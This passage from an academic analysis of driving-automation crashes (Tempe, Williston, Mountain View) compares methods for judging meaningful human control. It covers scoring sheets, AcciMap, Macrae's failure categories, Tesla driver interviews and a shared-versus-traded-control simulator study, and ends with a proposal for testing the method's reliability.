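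The totals for the four crashes hardly differ, so V is small. If V were 0.1 in the same example, even five raters would reach only 0.29. More raters would help, and so would a more varied set of cases.

The investigators' side of the comparison also needs raters, because somebody has to decide what the NTSB "found". An Associated Press story by Lowy (2017), *Investigators fault driver in Tesla Autopilot crash*, shows how far a summary can shift the emphasis. The headline blames the Williston driver, but the first sentence says Autopilot's design limitations "played a major role". A coder who relied on the headline would record a different finding from one who relied on the first sentence.

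The scoring sheet's ranges partly address the problem that reasonable analysts may differ. But wide ranges make agreement too easy, since a range of 0 to 5 overlaps with any score. Analysts can also settle differences through discussion, as George and colleagues' coders did when they eventually agreed on 47 factors, but another pair might not have settled on the same 47.

### Other methods applied to the same crashes

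Specialists in accident analysis have studied the Tempe and Williston crashes with their own methods. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues compared eight of these methods on the Tempe collision in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*. They wanted a method that a national road collision investigation body could use in the UK, which has such bodies for air, sea and rail accidents but had none for roads.

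They recommended using AcciMap with an Actor Map, a chart of the people and organisations involved. An AcciMap arranges decisions, actions and conditions on levels, from the equipment and surroundings at the bottom to government policy and budgets at the top, and links those that influenced one another. Only AcciMap and STAMP-CAST, which analyses an accident as a breakdown of control, covered every level. AcciMap also accounted for six of seven principles of how accidents happen, more than any other method.

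This comparison is also partly circular, because the seven principles come from Jens Rasmussen, who devised AcciMap. Stanton and colleagues concede that AcciMap's good result is perhaps no surprise. They rated how practical each method was from their own experience. They also warn that AcciMap has no built-in list of categories, which makes it flexible but raises doubts about whether different analysts would produce the same map. The Delft methods are therefore not unusual in lacking proof of reliability.

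Stanton and Salmon's resulting analysis of Tempe, in *Actor Map and AcciMap*, shifts attention from the driver and the pedestrian to influences in the wider system without which the collision would not have happened. Tracking and tracing similarly widen the focus, since they also cover engineers, managers and regulators. But an AcciMap can easily include factors that the scores handle badly, such as the pedestrian's decision to cross or, in another crash, a truck driver's failure to yield.

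Tracing adds a check on whether any one person understood the danger and was in a position to answer for it. A map of influences does not show this, even if every entry is accurate.

AcciMap misses only one principle, the gradual drift from safe to unsafe practice. The scoring sheet misses this drift too, because the sheet describes a single moment. An analyst who scored Uber's test programme every few months might have seen control weaken before the crash.

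Macrae concentrates on how Uber's organisation and technology produced the risk. He classifies the causes as structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (what people knew or failed to know) and cultural. Within these groups he names recurring patterns, including "vigilance dependency", a safety function that works only while a person is paying attention. "Supervisory degradation" covers Uber's move to a single operator, and "test permeability" refers to new software reaching public roads without first having to pass a fixed set of track tests.

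Macrae's analysis shows how failures combine better than the scores do. He links the reclassifications, the missing path prediction and the rules on braking as a "failure cascade", in which each failure led into the next. A tracking grade of "unmet" records the result but not this sequence. But Macrae developed his categories from this crash, so they were bound to fit it, and he calls the framework provisional. His patterns also show what Uber lacked, but not whether anyone there could have been held responsible for it.

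Banks, Plant and Stanton analyse the Williston crash in *Driver error or designer error*. They complain that investigators often cite human error but do little to explain it. They treat the driver and the automation as a team and apply the Perceptual Cycle Model, in which people's expectations guide where they look and what they do, and what they then perceive confirms or corrects those expectations. In a model of this kind, if Autopilot copes with everything for half an hour, the driver expects more strongly that it will continue to cope. He then looks at the road less, so he has fewer chances to discover that he is wrong.

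That explains the driver's inattention better than a score of 1 on aspect C, which records his poor supervision but not what caused it. According to *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025), Banks has also argued that it is ethically questionable to blame drivers for failures that originate in the design of partial automation. Tracing supports part of this argument, because it involves looking for someone else who was fit to be held responsible. But it would not excuse a driver who knew the system's limits and ignored them.

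### Drives on which nobody was hurt

None of these methods addresses how analysts choose their cases. Suppose that people make a million trips with partial automation and are poorly in control on 100,000 of them. The chance of a crash is 1 in 10,000 on the poorly controlled trips and 1 in 100,000 on the rest. The expected number of crashes is then 10 on the poorly controlled trips and 9 on the others. Investigators would examine these 19 crashes but never hear of the 99,990 poorly controlled trips that ended without one. An analyst who found poor control in all 19 crashes would be wrong about nine of them and could not tell this from the list of crashes.

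Investigators still have good reasons to start with crashes. A crash leaves data and witnesses, and gives investigators the legal power to obtain evidence from both. They can also explain one death without a sample of uneventful journeys. The objection applies to the larger claim that low scores distinguish vehicles under poor control from those under good control, which needs evidence from ordinary driving.

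Suryana and colleagues used interviews with 103 drivers of Teslas equipped with Autopilot or Full Self-Driving Beta, an early version of Tesla's more capable system. They excluded four interviews in German, which left 99. The interviews took place over Zoom and lasted 78 minutes on average. The interviewers had conducted them for an earlier project and had not mentioned meaningful human control.

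To assess tracking, the researchers searched the transcripts for passages about four safety functions. They judged whether each function had worked as Tesla describes it and whether the driver felt safe or trusted it. For blind spot monitoring and lane departure avoidance, more than 80 per cent of mentions were positive on both counts. Mentions of automatic emergency braking and collision warnings were more mixed, with complaints of braking for no reason and of missed debris. Drivers never felt positive about a function in passages where it had failed.

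An earlier analysis of the same interviews reached a different result on that last point. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, looked at driving tasks such as braking and changing lanes, and at whether the car did what the driver wanted. Adding up their counts for the four tasks gives these totals:

| Driver's perception | Car tracked the driver's reasons | Car did not |
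|---|---|---|
| Safe | 41 | 13 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trust | 22 | 2 |
| Lack of trust | 1 | 9 |

In 13 passages here, drivers felt safe although the car had not done what they wanted. One paper compares the car with Tesla's specifications and the other with the driver's wishes, so the two do not contradict each other. But they show how much a count of tracking failures depends on the coding scheme, even for the same interviews.

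A list of fatal crashes leaves out evidence like the 61 passages in the right-hand column. These passages don't give a failure rate, because the search found only those in which certain words occurred close together. The counts also cover only the car, while tracking is supposed to cover the driver as well. One driver felt safe because he kept his foot near the accelerator and could override sudden braking. Another had to take over to keep the car from running over a piece of wood on the highway. The scoring sheet would grade both reasons as met, because the car and driver together responded in time.

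For tracing, the researchers relied on questions about what drivers usually do. The number of drivers who mentioned each theme was as follows:

| Requirement | Themes and number of drivers |
|---|---|
| Hands on the wheel | Both hands 39; one hand 13; depends on Autopilot or Full Self-Driving 16 |
| Staying alert | Watching the surroundings 17; less alert on highways 7; depends on the system 26 |
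| Ready to correct the car | Using the wheel 19; using the pedals 10; depends on the system 28 |
| Responsibility | Accepts control and responsibility 19 |

Drivers generally reported being less alert and less prepared with Autopilot, which they trusted more. One driver rested his hands under the wheel on quiet highways and would "just jiggle the wheel a little bit" when a prompt appeared. The Williston driver's record of brief touches after each warning looks rather similar. If such habits are common among people who have never crashed, they alone cannot explain his crash.

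Suryana and colleagues conclude that Tesla's systems do not fully satisfy the conditions for meaningful human control. Their evidence on tracking supports this better than their evidence on tracing. They count keeping both hands on the wheel as knowledge, but a driver can do that without knowing that the car may not brake for a crossing truck. They assess only drivers, because Tesla makes drivers responsible, but under the theory a designer could also meet the tracing condition. They also kept only themes that at least five drivers had mentioned, so four drivers could have denied all responsibility without this appearing in the results.

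The participants came from online groups for Tesla enthusiasts, and Tesla had granted access to Full Self-Driving Beta partly based on drivers' safety scores. The participants may well be more careful than other drivers, or at least more eager to sound careful. The researchers acknowledge several of these limits and recommend adding vehicle data and a check by a second coder.

### Changing the design while the danger stays the same

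Interviews cannot establish how a driver would react in an emergency, so the simulator experiment is more useful here. George and colleagues had each participant face the undetected motorcyclist with two versions of the automation. With shared control, the person and the software both applied force to the steering wheel continuously. With traded control, the software gave up control when the person turned the wheel firmly enough, and took it back about a second after the person let go.

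The researchers predicted eight differences in behaviour between the versions and confirmed four. With shared control, people reacted faster, intervened more often, needed a lower peak force and kept more time between themselves and a collision. The people and the danger were the same and only the design changed, a comparison that fatal crashes cannot provide. The result supports the view that part of what looks like a driver's ability comes from the car.

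The links between behaviour and people's own ratings were much weaker. The researchers confirmed one of 15 predicted links: the more the person and the software pushed against each other, the less the person felt the car understood them. Apart from the unexpected link between slower reactions and a stronger sense of control, they found no significant evidence for the rest, though with 24 participants they could easily have missed some.

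People rated their responsibility fairly high with both versions, so feeling responsible did not depend on a design that made it easy to act. The researchers had told everyone beforehand that the automation might cause a collision and that they had to intervene, which seems to have been enough to make people feel responsible.

The experiment provides little evidence about complacency. Each participant drove for about 14 minutes in the main trials, at a fixed 50 km/h and without pedals, and the automation failed on every automated trip. The Mountain View driver, by contrast, had a long, mostly uneventful stretch before a single error.

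Data of this sort also seem to suit tracking better than tracing. Suryana concludes in the 2026 dissertation that records of behaviour can capture aspects of tracking, but that nobody can infer tracing from behaviour alone. Crash investigators mostly have records of behaviour, especially when the driver has died.

### A test the method could fail

A proper test would need two groups who do not see each other's work. The first group, perhaps five raters, would receive only the factual record of each case. This is feasible with the NTSB's material, since its public file on Tempe includes separate factual reports on the automation, the vehicle, the road, Uber's operations and the operator. An editor would remove any analysis, recommendations and mention of later design changes. The raters would then complete their sheets alone and give them to a third party before anyone opened the findings.

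The second group would read the NTSB's findings without seeing the scores. They would record whether the NTSB had criticised, cleared or not considered each person, organisation and function. The organisers would decide beforehand which scores to compare with which findings.

Tempe would make a poor test case because most qualified raters already know what the NTSB concluded. New investigations would be better. The NTSB often releases its factual reports before it determines a probable cause, so raters could record their judgments before the findings exist.

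The cases should include non-fatal crashes, near misses and uneventful drives, on similar roads and with similar automation. Researchers already have some recordings of ordinary use. *Is partially automated driving a bad idea*, for instance, analyses video of a Tesla Model S on Autopilot on the open road. Every record would stop shortly before the outcome, so that raters could not tell a fatal trip from a safe one. For some cases, the organisers could tell half the raters that somebody died and the other half that the car stopped in time. The difference between the two groups' scores would measure outcome bias directly, as in the study of anaesthetists.

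An uneventful drive has no NTSB findings to compare with, so it needs another standard. Because the drivers are alive, they could answer questions about what the car can do and what they would accept responsibility for, then face a series of hazards in a simulator. If the scores for understanding and use are valid, drivers with low scores should miss more of these hazards than drivers with high scores.

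The method should also be compared with alternatives, such as a group of raters using AcciMap or a fixed rule that every driver was inattentive and every design allowed it. That rule would have done very well on the four main crashes.

The organisers would have to define failure in advance. They could measure consistency between raters with Krippendorff's alpha, which suits ordered scores and more than two raters. Researchers usually regard values from 0.67 as acceptable and above 0.80 as strong, so a value below 0.67 on any aspect would mean that its scores depend too much on the rater. The method would also fail if attentive drivers scored no better than inattentive ones, if a changed ending moved the scores as much as a real difference in the driving did, or if the fixed rule matched the NTSB's findings as well as the method did.
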